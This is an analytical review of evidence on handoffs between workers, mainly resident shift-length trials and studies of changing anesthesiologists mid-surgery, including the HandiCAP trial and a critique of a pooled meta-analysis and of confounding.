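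The same orientation time matters much less in a longer shift. Half an hour of orientation makes a ten-minute relay impossible but adds only 7 percent to the time needed in eight-hour shifts (480 ÷ 450 = 1.07). Even two hours would add only a third. The model also applies to hospitals and follow-the-sun teams, but the relay's slowdown is a poor guide to how much time they lose.

Short turns can also work well when there is little to read. In *Learning to solve complex tasks by growing knowledge culturally across generations*, Tessler, Madeano and colleagues (2021) arranged 80 people in ten chains of eight to play simple video games with unfamiliar rules. Each player had two lives per game and then left a message for the next. Counted in lives, the chains learned about as fast as other people who played alone with unlimited lives, even though every new player in a chain had to start from the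 first level.

By the eighth player, a typical message was still only six sentences long. It contained rules and warnings, such as which objects were dangerous. The next player did not have to continue a half-finished game. Players also had a reason to write helpful messages, because Tessler and colleagues paid them a bonus that depended partly on how well the next player did. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) describes a similar experiment in which AI agents did less well. A chain of eight agents learned about as much as a single agent did in four lives.

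Programming can work in short turns too, if someone divides it up beforehand. *Large-Scale Microtask Programming* (Aghayi, 2020) describes a small study in which nine developers correctly implemented 27 of the 34 behaviors specified for a to-do list service. They worked through self-contained tasks, with a median time of under five minutes per task. The developers took up to half an hour to submit their first task, so a ten-minute limit might have stopped them at the start. But they stayed on the project and did not have to relearn the system for every task. A client had also specified in advance what the service should do, and software created and assigned the tasks, whereas Ought's players had to work out how to divide the work during their ten minutes.

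## What a handoff can gain: rest and fresh eyes

Ought's relay players stopped after ten minutes, long before they got tired. A hospital resident may work 30 hours without going home, and without a handoff, patients near the end of such a shift are treated by someone who has been up all night. Handing off at that point can help because the receiver may be better rested and may also notice a mistake that the sender would have missed even when fully alert.

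### What tiredness does to doctors

Sleep loss clearly impairs people in laboratories. *Delinking resident duty hours from patient safety* describes an analysis of 60 studies of nearly 2,000 people, about half of them residents. Performance on a wide range of tests fell by 1.5 standard deviations after less than 30 hours awake. A drop of that size would take an average person down to about the 7th percentile of rested people. Residents' performance fell less than other people's.

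Harm to patients is harder to find. Harvard Medical School's *Effect of Physician Fatigue on Subsequent Day Surgeries* describes a study of 498,234 daytime operations, 13,098 of which involved a surgeon who had also operated the night before. After adjustment, 5.9 percent of patients died or had a major complication, whether or not the surgeon had operated the night before. Another study looked at operations that began after an anesthesiologist had worked for at least 16 hours without a break between shifts. ReachMD's *Extended Anesthesiologist Work Periods and Postoperative Outcomes* (2026) reports that the study's main measure, a combination of several bad outcomes, did not differ significantly, but more patients died in hospital.

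Neither study settles how dangerous tired doctors are. A surgeon who has had a bad night may postpone the next day's hardest operation, which would hide some of the harm from fatigue. Patients who need surgery 16 hours into an anesthesiologist's shift may be sicker than their records show, which would make that harm look greater than it is.

### Four trials of shorter shifts

A hospital that shortens its residents' shifts still has the same patients to cover. It can give each resident more patients at a time, or hire more residents and accept more handoffs.

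Landrigan, Rothschild and colleagues (2004), in *Effect of Reducing Interns’ Work Hours on Serious Medical Errors*, tested the option with more handoffs in two adult intensive care units in Boston. On the traditional schedule, each intern regularly worked from seven in the morning until noon the next day or later. On the new schedule, one intern worked until ten in the evening and another took over from nine until one the next afternoon, which left an hour for the handoff. Interns slept nearly an hour more per day. Physicians followed them around the clock and noted suspected errors, which two other doctors classified without knowing the schedule. Interns made 100.1 serious errors per 1,000 patient-days on the new schedule and 136.0 on the traditional one. (A patient-day is one day of care for one patient.)

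The evidence is somewhat weaker than the paper suggests when it reports that chance would produce such a gap less than once in a thousand trials. There were 176 errors in 1,294 patient-days on the long shifts and 91 in 909 on the short ones, and a standard comparison of those counts gives a probability of one or two in a hundred. The data are compatible with anything from about 5 to 75 percent more errors on the long shifts. Preventable injuries in the units as a whole were equally common on both schedules, although the trial was too small to detect a moderate difference.

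From 2011, American rules limited first-year residents to 16-hour shifts. Two large trials then compared training programs that followed the standard rules, including this limit, with "flexible" programs that could schedule longer shifts and less time off between them. FIRST (2016) randomized surgical programs, and patients did equally well in both groups, according to NEJM Journal Watch. iCOMPARE (2019) randomized 63 internal medicine programs, according to its protocol, *Development of the individualised Comparative Effectiveness of Models Optimizing Patient Safety*. Flexible hours did not worsen the trend in deaths within 30 days by more than one percentage point, the limit set for the trial. For readmissions and long hospital stays, the results could not rule out a worsening beyond the trial's limits.

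One percentage point is a wide margin. In Farid and colleagues' study of Medicare patients, 10.6 percent died within 30 days of leaving hospital, so one more percentage point would mean nearly a tenth more deaths.

The most surprising result came from ROSTERS, a trial that Landrigan also led in six children's intensive care units. In random order, each unit spent eight months on a schedule with shifts of 24 hours or more and eight months on one with shifts of at most 16 hours. *Effect on Patient Safety of a Resident Physician Schedule without 24-Hour Shifts* (Landrigan, Rahman and colleagues, 2020) reports that residents made 97.1 serious errors per 1,000 patient-days on the schedule with shorter shifts and 79.0 on the one with longer shifts. The rate was 23 percent higher with shorter shifts, and 53 percent higher after the researchers adjusted for the unit and the period. The researchers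 had expected the opposite, so wishful thinking is unlikely to explain the result.

| Trial | Doctors | Extra sleep with shorter shifts | Patients per doctor with shorter shifts | Outcome with shorter shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston, 2004 | Interns in two adult intensive care units | Nearly an hour a day | About the same | 26% fewer serious errors by interns |
| FIRST, 2016 | Surgical residents | No figure | No figure | Deaths and serious complications about equal |
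| iCOMPARE, 2019 | Internal medicine residents | 11 minutes a day | No figure | Deaths about equal |
| ROSTERS, 2020 | Residents in six children's intensive care units | 33 minutes a day | 8.8 instead of 6.7 | 53% more serious errors by residents |

### More rest, but more patients

When the Boston hospital shortened its interns' shifts, it added a fourth intern to each team of three. Three interns working about 80 hours a week provide 240 hours, and four working about 62 provide 248, so each patient had roughly as much of an intern's time as before. With only three interns working 62 hours each, the total would have fallen by more than a fifth.

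The units in ROSTERS chose their own staffing for the new schedule, and the average number of patients per resident rose by 31 percent. Errors increased only in the three units where residents already had the most patients. In the unit with the fewest patients per resident, errors fell by about three quarters. This pattern suggests that workload canceled the benefit of rest, but it comes from six units, and the researchers looked for it only after seeing the results.

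They also tried to adjust for workload, but the result depended on the method. In one version of the calculation, the error rate was 46 percent lower on shorter shifts than on longer ones. In another it was 26 percent lower, and in a third it was 32 percent higher. Workload and schedule had changed together, so the model had little information for separating their effects.

More frequent handoffs could also explain the extra errors. The number of patients who changed doctor each evening rose in all six units. Landrigan and colleagues doubt that this was the main cause, because only three units got worse. That is a reasonable argument that handoffs alone didn't cause the errors, but handoffs may do more harm where residents are overloaded. A doctor with nine patients has less time to explain each one than a doctor with six, and the doctor taking over has less time to ask questions.

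Workload isn't needed to explain the result of iCOMPARE, because interns in the two groups slept almost the same amount. They averaged 6.85 hours a day in flexible programs and 7.03 hours in programs with the 16-hour limit, according to Physician's Weekly. An extra 11 minutes of sleep is unlikely to prevent many deaths, regardless of the handoffs. The result of FIRST is harder to interpret. As Landrigan and colleagues point out, that trial let hospitals change their schedules in different ways and did not collect data on residents' workload, so it cannot show whether a heavier workload canceled a benefit from rest.

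### What equal outcomes can hide

The equal death rates in iCOMPARE may mean that rest and extra handoffs both had large effects that canceled out, or that both had small ones. The trial's sleep data make a small effect of rest more plausible. iCOMPARE therefore doesn't show that handoffs are harmless, or that sending tired doctors home makes up for their harm.

The trials also had no group without handoffs, because even residents on 28-hour shifts handed over their patients when they left. In ROSTERS, most patients changed doctor in the evening even on the long schedule. Shorter shifts added a handoff only for patients whose daytime resident would otherwise have stayed overnight.

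The Boston result is more informative because the two effects did not cancel. The gain from the new schedule must have exceeded the harm from its extra handoffs, which were often poor. The interns never fully adopted the sign-out form the researchers designed, and the night intern often did not know the history of patients who had arrived during the day. But the whole gain may not have come from rest. Serious diagnostic errors by interns fell by far the most in relative terms, from 24 on the long shifts to 3 on the short ones. A rested intern may think more clearly, but splitting the shift also meant that another intern considered each new patient within hours.

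Adding older and weaker studies does not resolve the question. Daitch, Poran and Leibovici (2025), in *The impact of shortening shifts of physicians during their residency*, reviewed 108 studies, eight of them randomized. Shifts of 16 hours or less were associated with lower mortality (odds ratio 0.84), but the two randomized trials that measured mortality showed practically no difference (combined risk ratio 1.02). Many of the other studies compared the years before and after a reform, when hospitals may have improved for unrelated reasons. When Daitch and colleagues excluded studies that ran for more than five years, the apparent benefit of shorter shifts outside surgery disappeared.

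A handoff also provides no rest if the receiver is tired. Some hospitals use "night floats", residents who cover the night so that colleagues on long shifts can sleep. The Boston researchers rejected this arrangement partly because night floats know the patients less well and may be short of sleep themselves.

### Problems that a change of anesthetist revealed

Anesthesia is a good place to look for errors caught by fresh eyes because one person can take over from another during an operation, with the patient and the monitors in full view. A 1982 study by Jeffrey Cooper and colleagues drew on 1,089 reports of preventable errors and equipment failures. According to *Summary Table of Intraoperative Handoff Studies* (2013), the person taking over discovered and corrected an error in 28 incidents, and the change of staff contributed to an error in 10.

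The finding that relief could help challenged normal practice, because anesthetists were then expected to stay with a patient for the whole operation (Cooper and Kamdar, 2010, *Tacit Handover, Overt Mishap*). Errors after poor handoffs included giving the wrong drug or dose and switching to a technique that was unsafe for the patient.

An incident study contains only what people noticed, remembered and chose to report, so we can't conclude from one that changing anesthetists helps almost three times as often as it hurts. When a receiver finds a disconnected tube, the link to the change of staff is obvious. If the receiver gives the wrong dose an hour later because the sender forgot to mention something, it may look like an ordinary mistake. A problem that both of them overlook doesn't get reported at all.

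An invented example shows how far underreporting could distort the ratio. Suppose 1,000 changes of staff reveal 14 existing errors and cause 20 new ones. If people report all 14 discoveries but trace only 5 of the new errors to the change, the reports will show 14 helpful changes and 5 harmful ones. That is the same ratio as 28 to 10, although the changes did more harm than good.

The bias could also go the other way, because a receiver who turns a valve back to the right setting may never mention it, especially if the sender is a friend or a superior. Some discoveries also make no difference, because the sender would have noticed the problem a minute later.

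The balance may depend on how a hospital carries out the change. In the 1970s, preliminary results from a second hospital that Cooper's group studied showed that staff changes there caused as many incidents as they revealed. The 1982 counts are good evidence that fresh eyes catch problems, but they do not show how often this happens or whether it outweighs the errors that handoffs cause.

### Short breaks

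An anesthetist who takes a break hands the patient to a colleague for that time. The colleague sees the case for the first time, and the anesthetist returns with a fresh view of it while still remembering most of the earlier part of the operation. If rest and fresh eyes are valuable, breaks should show their benefits with fewer of the usual drawbacks of a handoff.

*Intraoperative Care Transitions Are Not Associated with Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* (Terekhov et al., 2016) examined 140,754 operations at one American hospital. Breaks, after which the first anesthetist returns, were associated with slightly fewer deaths and major complications (odds ratio 0.933, 95 percent confidence interval 0.890 to 0.977), according to a review, *Does intraoperative anesthesia handovers associated with adverse outcomes?* (Zou, Chen and Zhang, 2026). If 10 percent of patients without a break had a bad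 outcome, about 9.4 percent of similar patients with a break would. In a smaller group with more detailed records of complications, the odds ratio was 0.855. Complete handoffs, in which the first anesthetist does not return, showed no significant effect.

The researchers adjusted for the type and length of the operation and for how sick patients were beforehand, but they could not fully adjust for how the operation was going. Staff don't take breaks while a patient is bleeding heavily, so breaks may be more common in operations that are going well. That alone could produce a difference of this size. Even if breaks do help, the study cannot show whether the benefit comes from rest or from a second person looking at the case.

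### When a second look finds the mistake

In a good example from the Boston trial, colleagues caught an intern's error, though not at a handoff. The intern had reported that a patient with heart failure was stable, after calculating that the patient's fluid intake had exceeded output by only 20 milliliters over the past day. A nurse thought the patient looked overloaded with fluid and was struggling to breathe, and asked for another look. A senior resident repeated the calculation and found the true figure was 2,000 milliliters. The patient received a drug to remove the fluid and improved.

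The nurse could catch the error because four conditions held:

- She saw the evidence. The intern's figure was reassuring, but the patient's breathing was not.
- She had time to look at the patient and think about what she saw.
- She thought differently from the intern. She started from how the patient looked, and he or she had started from the fluid chart.
- She could object, and a senior colleague took the objection seriously.

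A receiver at a handoff often lacks at least one of these. For example, all 41 players in Ought's longest relay could read the faulty line of code but had too little time to question it.

In *Nursing handovers as resilient points of care*, Drach-Zahavy and Hadid (2015) followed 200 nursing handoffs and looked for treatment errors during the next shift. They found dosage discrepancies in 23 percent of cases. Errors were less common when the incoming nurses took part in the conversation, for example by asking questions face to face, which supports giving receivers an active role. A question can expose an assumption that the sender did not realize needed justifying. But nurses may also ask more questions on well-staffed wards or about simpler patients, either of which would lower the error rate even if the questions had no effect.

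### Inheriting a wrong diagnosis

Suppose a man arrives in the evening, short of breath because a blood clot has traveled from his leg to his lungs. His doctor sees a faint shadow on the X-ray, diagnoses pneumonia and starts antibiotics. At ten o'clock the evening doctor hands him over as a stable patient with pneumonia whose oxygen level needs checking at midnight. The night doctor repeats this accurately and the evening doctor confirms it, so the handoff is done perfectly but the diagnosis is still wrong.

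The clues are still there: the man has no fever, his heart is racing and one of his calves is swollen. Whether the night doctor connects these signs depends on the same conditions that helped the nurse in Boston.

| Condition | What would help the night doctor | What could prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | She examines the man and looks at the X-ray herself | She reads only the word "pneumonia" |
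| Time | She has ten quiet minutes at the bedside | She is covering 40 other patients |
| Different thinking | She asks what else makes someone breathless without a fever | She has already seen three cases of pneumonia that night |
| Freedom to object | She can order a scan or wake a senior doctor | The senior doctor made the diagnosis |

The inherited diagnosis can also change how she reads new evidence. If the man needs more oxygen at midnight, a doctor with no prior opinion might wonder what is wrong with him, but one who believes he has pneumonia is likely to conclude that it is getting worse and change the antibiotics. She will then write in her note to the morning doctor that the pneumonia did not respond to the first drug, which makes the diagnosis look better established than it was the evening before.

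In a real case that Cooper and Kamdar analyze, an entry on the operating schedule misled the doctor who took over. Doctors had placed a thin tube in a man's spine to drain fluid during surgery on his aorta. When an anesthesiologist tried to remove it two days later, it stretched and would not come out. A neurosurgeon advised trying again in the operating room under general anesthesia, and both doctors wrote this in the chart. The next day other operations overran, and an anesthesiologist arrived for the night shift knowing nothing about the problem. She saw "Spinal Drain Removal" on the schedule, knew how to remove spinal drains, and asked the head anesthesiologist for the case, who agreed. She pulled on the drain while the patient was awake, it broke, and the neurosurgeon had to operate to get the rest out.

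Unlike in an inherited misdiagnosis, the senders had the right plan and the receiver misunderstood it. But as in those cases, the evidence was in the chart and she did not read it, because the label seemed to be all she needed. Her experience made this worse, since a novice would probably have asked for instructions. The schedule also contained a clue, because doctors do not normally remove these drains in an operating room. Cooper and Kamdar suggest that it can be hard to ask a question when the answer seems obvious, especially of someone more senior.

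### More receivers do not guarantee detection

A mistake can survive a long chain of handoffs, even though each receiver gets a chance to find it. If each receiver independently has a 20 percent chance of finding an error, 33 percent of errors (0.8⁵) survive five handoffs.

That calculation assumes that all errors are equally easy to find. Suppose instead that half of them are visible to any careful receiver, who finds each one 40 percent of the time, and that the other half fit the inherited story so well that nobody questions them. The first receiver still finds 20 percent of all errors. But after five handoffs the surviving share is

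0.5 × 0.6⁵ + 0.5 = 54 percent,

and it will never fall below 50 percent, however long the chain becomes. Adding receivers who were trained in the same way and read the same notes mostly gives the easy errors another chance to be found. To find the others, somebody has to look at different evidence or approach the case differently.

### Designing handoffs to catch errors

Some changes would make detection more likely with little extra effort. The sender can state what supports a diagnosis and what does not fit it. Saying "Probably pneumonia, but he has no fever" takes two seconds longer than saying "pneumonia" and gives the receiver a reason to think about the diagnosis. Cooper and Kamdar recommend that the receiver always ask whether anything is unusual about the patient or the procedure. Making the question routine keeps receivers from looking ignorant when they ask it, and asking it would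 probably have saved the man with the spinal drain from a second operation.

They also wonder whether the usual order is wrong and the receiver should review a list and ask questions before the sender reports. An incoming air traffic controller already watches the traffic before the briefing. In a hospital, the night doctor could examine the breathless man and form an opinion before hearing the evening doctor's. This should help her catch the errors that fit the evening doctor's account, because she would not have heard it yet.

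However, a handoff saves time by letting the receiver rely on the sender's conclusions. If the night doctor spends ten minutes reassessing each of 40 patients independently, she will need almost seven hours. If she accepts every diagnosis, she can start work at once but will find few errors. A hospital could reserve independent reassessment for patients who are very sick, who are not improving as expected, or whose diagnosis is only a few hours old. Someone still has to choose these patients, and a sender who is confident in a wrong diagnosis will not select that patient for reassessment.

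There is little direct evidence that such designs work. Diagnostic errors fell by about a third in the nine-hospital study of I-PASS, and some of that drop could be because the receiver's summary helped clinicians catch errors. However, receivers using I-PASS summarize to show that they have understood the sender, not to check whether the sender is right.

Hospitals can also get a second look without a handoff. Of the 394 serious errors that Landrigan and colleagues recorded in the two Boston units, 186, or 47 percent, never reached the patient, usually because a nurse, pharmacist or more senior doctor intervened. In one case, an intern was about to put a needle into the left side of a patient's chest when the senior resident walked in and pointed out that the fluid was on the right. The senior resident caught the error without taking over the patient, so the intern, who knew the case, could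 continue on the correct side.

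## Changing anesthesiologists during surgery: cohort studies and a randomized trial

An anesthesiologist keeps a patient unconscious, breathing and stable during surgery, but may leave before the operation ends. In a complete handoff, a colleague takes over and the first anesthesiologist does not return. Any serious harm from the handoff should appear within weeks, so researchers have been able to compare very large groups of patients and, in one trial, randomly assign patients to have a handoff or not.

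### One extra bad outcome in 15 patients

The most alarming figures come from the largest of the 14 studies that Zou and colleagues reviewed, which covered 313,066 adults who had major surgery in Ontario, Canada, between 2009 and 2015. The researchers identified 5,941 complete handoffs from a billing code that replacement anesthesiologists submit. Within 30 days, 44 percent of patients with a handoff had died, returned to hospital or had a major complication, compared with 29 percent of patients without one.

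Operations with a handoff were longer than those without (321 minutes on average, compared with 199) and more often urgent (42 percent, compared with 27). The researchers corrected for this by weighting patients until the two groups had similar operations, ages and illnesses. Short operations with a handoff were rare, so each counted much more than a long one with a handoff. The weighting shrank the difference in bad outcomes from 14.1 percentage points to 6.8, or about one extra bad outcome for every 15 handoffs. The adjusted death rates were 3.9 percent with a handoff and 2.7 percent without.

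The types of complications give some reason to doubt that handoffs caused all of the remaining difference. After adjustment, surgical wounds reopened in 6.4 percent of patients with a handoff and 3.5 percent of the others. An anesthesiologist's mistake could contribute to that, but a difficult operation seems a more likely cause. Pneumonia, which anesthesia can more easily affect, was also more common with a handoff, while rates of heart attack and stroke did not differ significantly. The records show how long an operation took, but not whether the surgeon had planned for that length or had run into trouble.

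The billing code used to identify handoffs may also have been inaccurate. The researchers excluded one hospital because it had used the code for patients who needed complicated care after surgery. If other hospitals occasionally did the same, the researchers would have counted some very sick patients as having had a handoff.

### Smaller effects in other hospitals

In *Intraoperative Transitions of Anesthesia Care*, Saager, Hesler and colleagues (2014) analyzed 135,810 patients at the Cleveland Clinic in Ohio. They counted handoffs between supervising anesthesiologists and between the residents and nurses working under them. The share of patients who died or had a major complication in hospital rose from 8.8 percent with no handoff to 21.2 percent with four or more. After adjustment, the odds rose 8 percent with each handoff. For a patient with an 8.8 percent risk, that is an increase of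 about 0.6 percentage points, a tenth of the Ontario estimate. It amounts to one extra bad outcome for every 150 or so handoffs.

The table compares these results with those of five other studies. A ratio above 1 means patients did worse after a handoff. The studies used different kinds of ratio, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

| Study | Patients | Outcome | Adjusted ratio (95% confidence interval) |
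|---|---|---|---|
| Ontario, major surgery | 313,066 | Death, readmission or major complication | 1.23 (1.16 to 1.32) |
| Saager and colleagues | 135,810 | Death or major complication | 1.08 per handoff (1.05 to 1.10) |
| Terekhov and colleagues | 140,754 | Death or major complication | 0.96 per handoff (0.90 to 1.02) |
| Two hospitals in Atlanta | 12,111 | Complication or readmission | 1.12 (0.96 to 1.31) |
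| Children's surgery, United States | 78,321 | Death or major complication | 0.92 (0.75 to 1.13) |
| Heart surgery, United States | 103,102 | Death | 1.16 (1.01 to 1.32) |
| Heart surgery, Ontario | 102,156 | Death within 30 days | 1.89 (1.41 to 2.54) |

The Cleveland study and the study by Terekhov and colleagues included similar numbers of patients and measured similar outcomes, but their confidence intervals do not overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference in results. The hospitals may have handed off patients differently, or the adjustments may have worked better in one study than in the other.

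In the Atlanta study, most of the apparent harm from handoffs disappeared after the researchers adjusted for the kind of operation in which handoffs happen. O'Reilly-Shah, Melanson and colleagues (2019), in *Lack of association between intraoperative handoff of care and postoperative complications*, counted a handoff as complete only if both the supervising anesthesiologist and the person in the room changed. Before adjustment, the odds of a bad outcome were 1.89 times as high after a complete handoff. Adjusting for age, sex and general health only reduced the ratio to 1.76. Adjusting also for the length and complexity of the operation, and for whether it started in the evening or at a weekend, reduced it to 1.12, which was no longer statistically significant.

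The two large studies of heart surgery both found more deaths after handoffs, but the size of the increase differed greatly. The Ontario study, *Association Between Handover of Anesthesiology Care and 1-Year Mortality* by Sun, Jones and colleagues, also looked at severe strokes, new dialysis, new heart failure and other outcomes that matter to patients. These were not significantly more common after a handoff, which is surprising if handoffs nearly doubled the death rate, but the data are compatible with an increase of up to 50%.

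Only 1.9 percent of patients in both Ontario studies had a handoff, while 39 percent in Cleveland had at least one. Where handoffs are rare, anesthesiologists may hand off mainly when an operation overruns or goes wrong, which would make handoffs look dangerous. Alternatively, anesthesiologists who rarely hand off patients may be worse at it. Neither explanation fits every study. The review by Zou and colleagues reports that among 927 patients who had bowel surgery at an American hospital, 43 percent had a handoff, and their odds of death or a major complication were still 1.44 times those of the other patients.

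### The HandiCAP trial

Randomly assigning handoffs is the best way to separate their effect from that of a difficult operation. Meersch, Weiss and colleagues (2022) did this in the HandiCAP trial, reported in *Effect of Intraoperative Handovers of Anesthesia Care on Mortality*. Between June 2019 and June 2021 they enrolled 1,817 adults at 12 German centers. All had serious illnesses besides the reason for their surgery, or a comparably severe condition, and were due to have a major operation expected to last at least two hours. The researchers randomly assigned each patient either to have a second anesthesiologist take over completely or to keep the first until the end. None of the centers used a standard handoff protocol.

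The main outcome combined death, readmission and serious complications within 30 days. Results were available for 1,772 patients.

| Outcome within 30 days | Handoff | No handoff | Difference in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the three | 268 of 891 (30%) | 284 of 881 (32%) | −2.5 (−6.8 to 1.9) |
| Death | 19 of 889 (2.1%) | 30 of 873 (3.4%) | −1.3 (−2.8 to 0.2) |
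| Readmission | 115 of 888 (13%) | 136 of 872 (16%) | −2.7 (−5.9 to 0.6) |
| Serious complication | 195 of 890 (22%) | 189 of 874 (22%) | +0.3 (−3.6 to 4.1) |

The differences are the published estimates, which do not exactly match the raw counts. The trial's abstract gives 33 percent for the group without handoffs, although 284 of 881 is 32 percent. The odds ratio for the combined outcome was 0.89 (confidence interval 0.72 to 1.10). Patients with a handoff did slightly better, but chance could easily explain the difference, so the trial is not evidence that handoffs help.

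The researchers had expected handoffs to do harm, according to the trial's registration, University Hospital Muenster's *Impact of Handover of Anesthesia Care on Adverse Postoperative Outcomes*. Meersch explained at a conference covered by ESAIC, the European anesthesiology society, that the anesthesiologists in the operating room did not know whether their patient was in the trial. Their supervisors knew, because they had to arrange the handoffs. A supervisor might have chosen a quiet moment for the change or watched the patient more closely afterwards, and either would have made handoffs look safer than they usually are.

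Meersch and colleagues told the anesthesiologists what information to pass on, but not how to do it, according to a Rethinking Clinical Trials summary of a talk by Meersch. These instructions may also have made the handoffs somewhat better than usual.

### How much harm the trial rules out

HandiCAP is strong evidence against an effect as large as the one in Ontario, at least for similar operations. The Ontario study estimated 6.8 extra bad outcomes per 100 patients, with an interval starting at 4.5, while the trial's upper limit was 1.9. For deaths, the Ontario estimate was 1.2 extra per 100 patients and the trial's upper limit was 0.2. The results for complications conflict less clearly, because Ontario's interval starts at 3.6 and the trial's extends to 4.1.

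The trial does not rule out a smaller harm. If a handoff multiplied the odds of a bad outcome by 1.08, as in Cleveland, it would raise a 32 percent risk to about 34 percent, or one extra bad outcome for about every 60 handoffs. That increase is just within the trial's confidence interval, and a hospital would want to avoid it. A trial would need about 24,000 patients, 13 times as many as HandiCAP enrolled, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it.

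The combined outcome also makes a small effect harder to detect. Nearly a third of the patients without a handoff had a bad outcome, mostly for reasons that had little to do with who gave the anesthetic. A few extra injuries from a forgotten allergy or a wrong dose would be hard to distinguish from chance variation in the number of other bad outcomes.

Like the trials of residents' shifts, HandiCAP measured the net effect of a handoff, but rest probably contributed less here. Anesthesia lasted a median of 267 minutes, and the first handoff typically came after 144. An anesthesiologist who stayed to the end had usually spent four or five hours on the case rather than a whole night. Unless the new anesthesiologists offset much of the harm from lost information by noticing things their colleagues had missed, that harm was probably modest too.

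That may be because much of what the incoming anesthesiologist needed was still in the room. The monitors showed the patient's condition, the anesthesia record listed the drugs, and the surgeon and nurses could answer questions. In Germany, a supervising anesthesiologist is also responsible for three or four operating rooms. If the supervisor stayed when the doctor in the room changed, someone who already knew the patient was still available.

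### Fourteen studies averaged together

A later review appears to contradict HandiCAP. In June 2026 Zou and colleagues combined studies of anesthesia handoffs covering more than a million patients in total and reported that death or complications were 1.44 times as likely after a handoff (95 percent confidence interval 1.23 to 1.69). The review includes HandiCAP and 13 cohort studies. The cohort studies compared patients who happened to have a handoff with those who did not. Only eight of the 14 studies contributed to the 1.44 figure.

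The eight studies disagreed far more than chance would explain. Statisticians measure this with I-squared, the share of the variation between results that goes beyond what chance alone would be expected to produce. To calculate it, they take each study's distance from the average, divide it by the study's margin of error (its standard error), square the result and add up the squares to get a total called *Q*. If *k* studies differed only by chance, *Q* would be about *k* − 1, so

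I² = (*Q* − (*k* − 1)) / *Q*.

Zou and colleagues report an I-squared of 97.6 percent. With eight studies, that means *Q* was about 290, compared with the 7 expected from chance alone. The studies were therefore not all measuring the same effect, so their average may not apply to any particular hospital. I-squared does not show how large the differences are in practical terms, because even small differences between very large studies can exceed chance. Zou and colleagues checked whether the severity of the surgery or the rank of the staff who changed explained the differences, and found that neither did.

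The average is also hard to reconcile with the studies behind it. The eight adjusted results for death or complications are 1.44 in the small study of bowel surgery, 1.23 in Ontario, and between 0.89 and 1.12 in the other six. Any average of them must therefore be below 1.44, and weighting them equally gives about 1.08. Zou and colleagues may have pooled unadjusted rates for some studies, since in both Ontario and Cleveland the raw rate of bad outcomes was about one and a half times as high with a handoff as without.

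Even a correct average would not settle whether handoffs do harm. Averaging many studies reduces chance error, but if all the cohort studies overestimate the harm because handoffs tend to happen in difficult operations, their average will overestimate it too. When results disagree as much as these do, the usual pooling method gives studies fairly equal weight, so one trial has little effect on the average when pooled with seven cohort studies.

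Zou and colleagues' result remained statistically significant when they left out any one study. That check can show whether a single unusual study is responsible for the result, but not whether most of the studies share the same bias. The quality ratings do not identify the more reliable cohorts either, because all 13 scored eight out of nine. HandiCAP is better evidence than the pooled figure for the average effect of one daytime handoff, although it had less than 0.2 percent as many patients as the review.

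### Nights, rare harms and repeated handoffs

HandiCAP did not include operations at night or on weekends. Handoffs might do more good at those times, because the outgoing anesthesiologist is more tired, or more harm, because the replacement is also tired and has fewer colleagues to ask. Saager and colleagues found that more handoffs went with worse outcomes in operations that started outside regular hours, but those were also the cases in which an emergency could most easily have caused both the extra handoffs and the worse outcomes.

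All the anesthesiologists in the trial were doctors, whereas nurse anesthetists do much of this work in the United States. The Cleveland results show no sign that this difference matters, since the adjusted odds ratio was 1.07 per handoff both for supervising anesthesiologists and for the residents and nurses they supervised.

The trial was also too small to rule out rare disasters. If one handoff in 2,000 led to a fatal drug mix-up, the 891 patients with a handoff would probably include no such case. If one did occur, comparing death rates would not reveal it among the trial's 49 deaths, though investigators could find it by examining how each patient died.

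The main outcome left out some more common harms. *Handover of anesthesia care is associated with an increased risk of delirium* reports that 23 of 102 older patients with a complete handoff (23 percent) became delirious within a week of surgery, compared with 88 of 598 without one (15 percent). These figures are unadjusted, and patients with a handoff also had more complications of other kinds, so longer or harder operations could explain the difference.

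No later trial has filled these gaps. Zou and colleagues searched for studies up to June 2025 and found only one randomized trial, HandiCAP. Newer cohort studies have the same problem as the older ones. *Checklist for intraoperative handoffs* describes a study of 121,077 operations at Wake Forest University School of Medicine in North Carolina, where the hospital added a structured handoff tool to its electronic records. Handoffs were not assigned at random, so any change in outcomes could have had other causes.

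HandiCAP also doesn't show how several handoffs affect one patient, because it compared patients who had no handoff with patients assigned to at least one. In Cleveland, 19 percent of patients had two or more. If each handoff multiplied the odds of a bad outcome by 1.08, four would multiply them by 1.36. The second handoff could also do more harm than the first, because the anesthesiologist handing over did not see the start of the operation and knows about it only from what the first one explained or wrote down. The cohort studies provide little evidence on this. In one study of heart surgery, 224 patients had two or more handoffs, and the results are compatible with anything from about a third of the usual odds of death to almost double.

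## Why the harm of handoffs is hard to measure

Most cohort studies of anesthesia found worse outcomes after a handoff, but the randomized HandiCAP trial did not. Confounding could explain the conflict, because handoffs occur more often in cases that already differ in risk, which can create or distort an association between handoffs and outcomes. Confounding can also hide harm, so the true effect could be larger than the published one.

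### A handoff that does nothing

Suppose that handoffs have no effect, and that a hospital performs 10,000 operations. Of these, 9,000 are short, with a 10 percent risk of complications, and anesthesiologists hand off 1 percent of them. The other 1,000 are long, with a 40 percent risk, and anesthesiologists hand off 15 percent.

| Operations | Complications with a handoff | Complications without one |
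|---|---|---|
| Short | 9 of 90 (10%) | 891 of 8,910 (10%) |
| Long | 60 of 150 (40%) | 340 of 850 (40%) |
| All | 69 of 240 (28.8%) | 1,231 of 9,760 (12.6%) |

Complications are 2.3 times as common after a handoff, but only because most handoffs happen in long operations. In the Atlanta study by O'Reilly-Shah and colleagues, operations with a complete handoff lasted 294 minutes on average, and the rest lasted 139.

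Comparing long operations with long ones and short with short gives the right answer here only because all long operations carry the same risk. If half of the long operations lasted about four hours and half about eight, their risks could differ and the comparison could be wrong.

| Long operations | Complications with a handoff | Complications without one |
|---|---|---|
| Four hours | 6 of 20 (30%) | 144 of 480 (30%) |
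| Eight hours | 65 of 130 (50%) | 185 of 370 (50%) |
| All long operations | 71 of 150 (47%) | 329 of 850 (39%) |

A researcher who knows only that an operation was "long" would now find complications 1.2 times as common after a handoff, even though handoffs still have no effect in this example. Using narrower duration groups reduces the problem but doesn't always remove it. The Ontario researchers sorted operations into ten groups by duration, but the longest group had no upper limit.

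### Complications that lengthen the work

A complication can also cause a handoff. Suppose a surgeon damages an artery and needs two hours to repair it. The operation runs past the end of the anesthesiologist's shift, so a colleague takes over. The hospital's database lists a handoff and a serious bleed, but may not show which came first.

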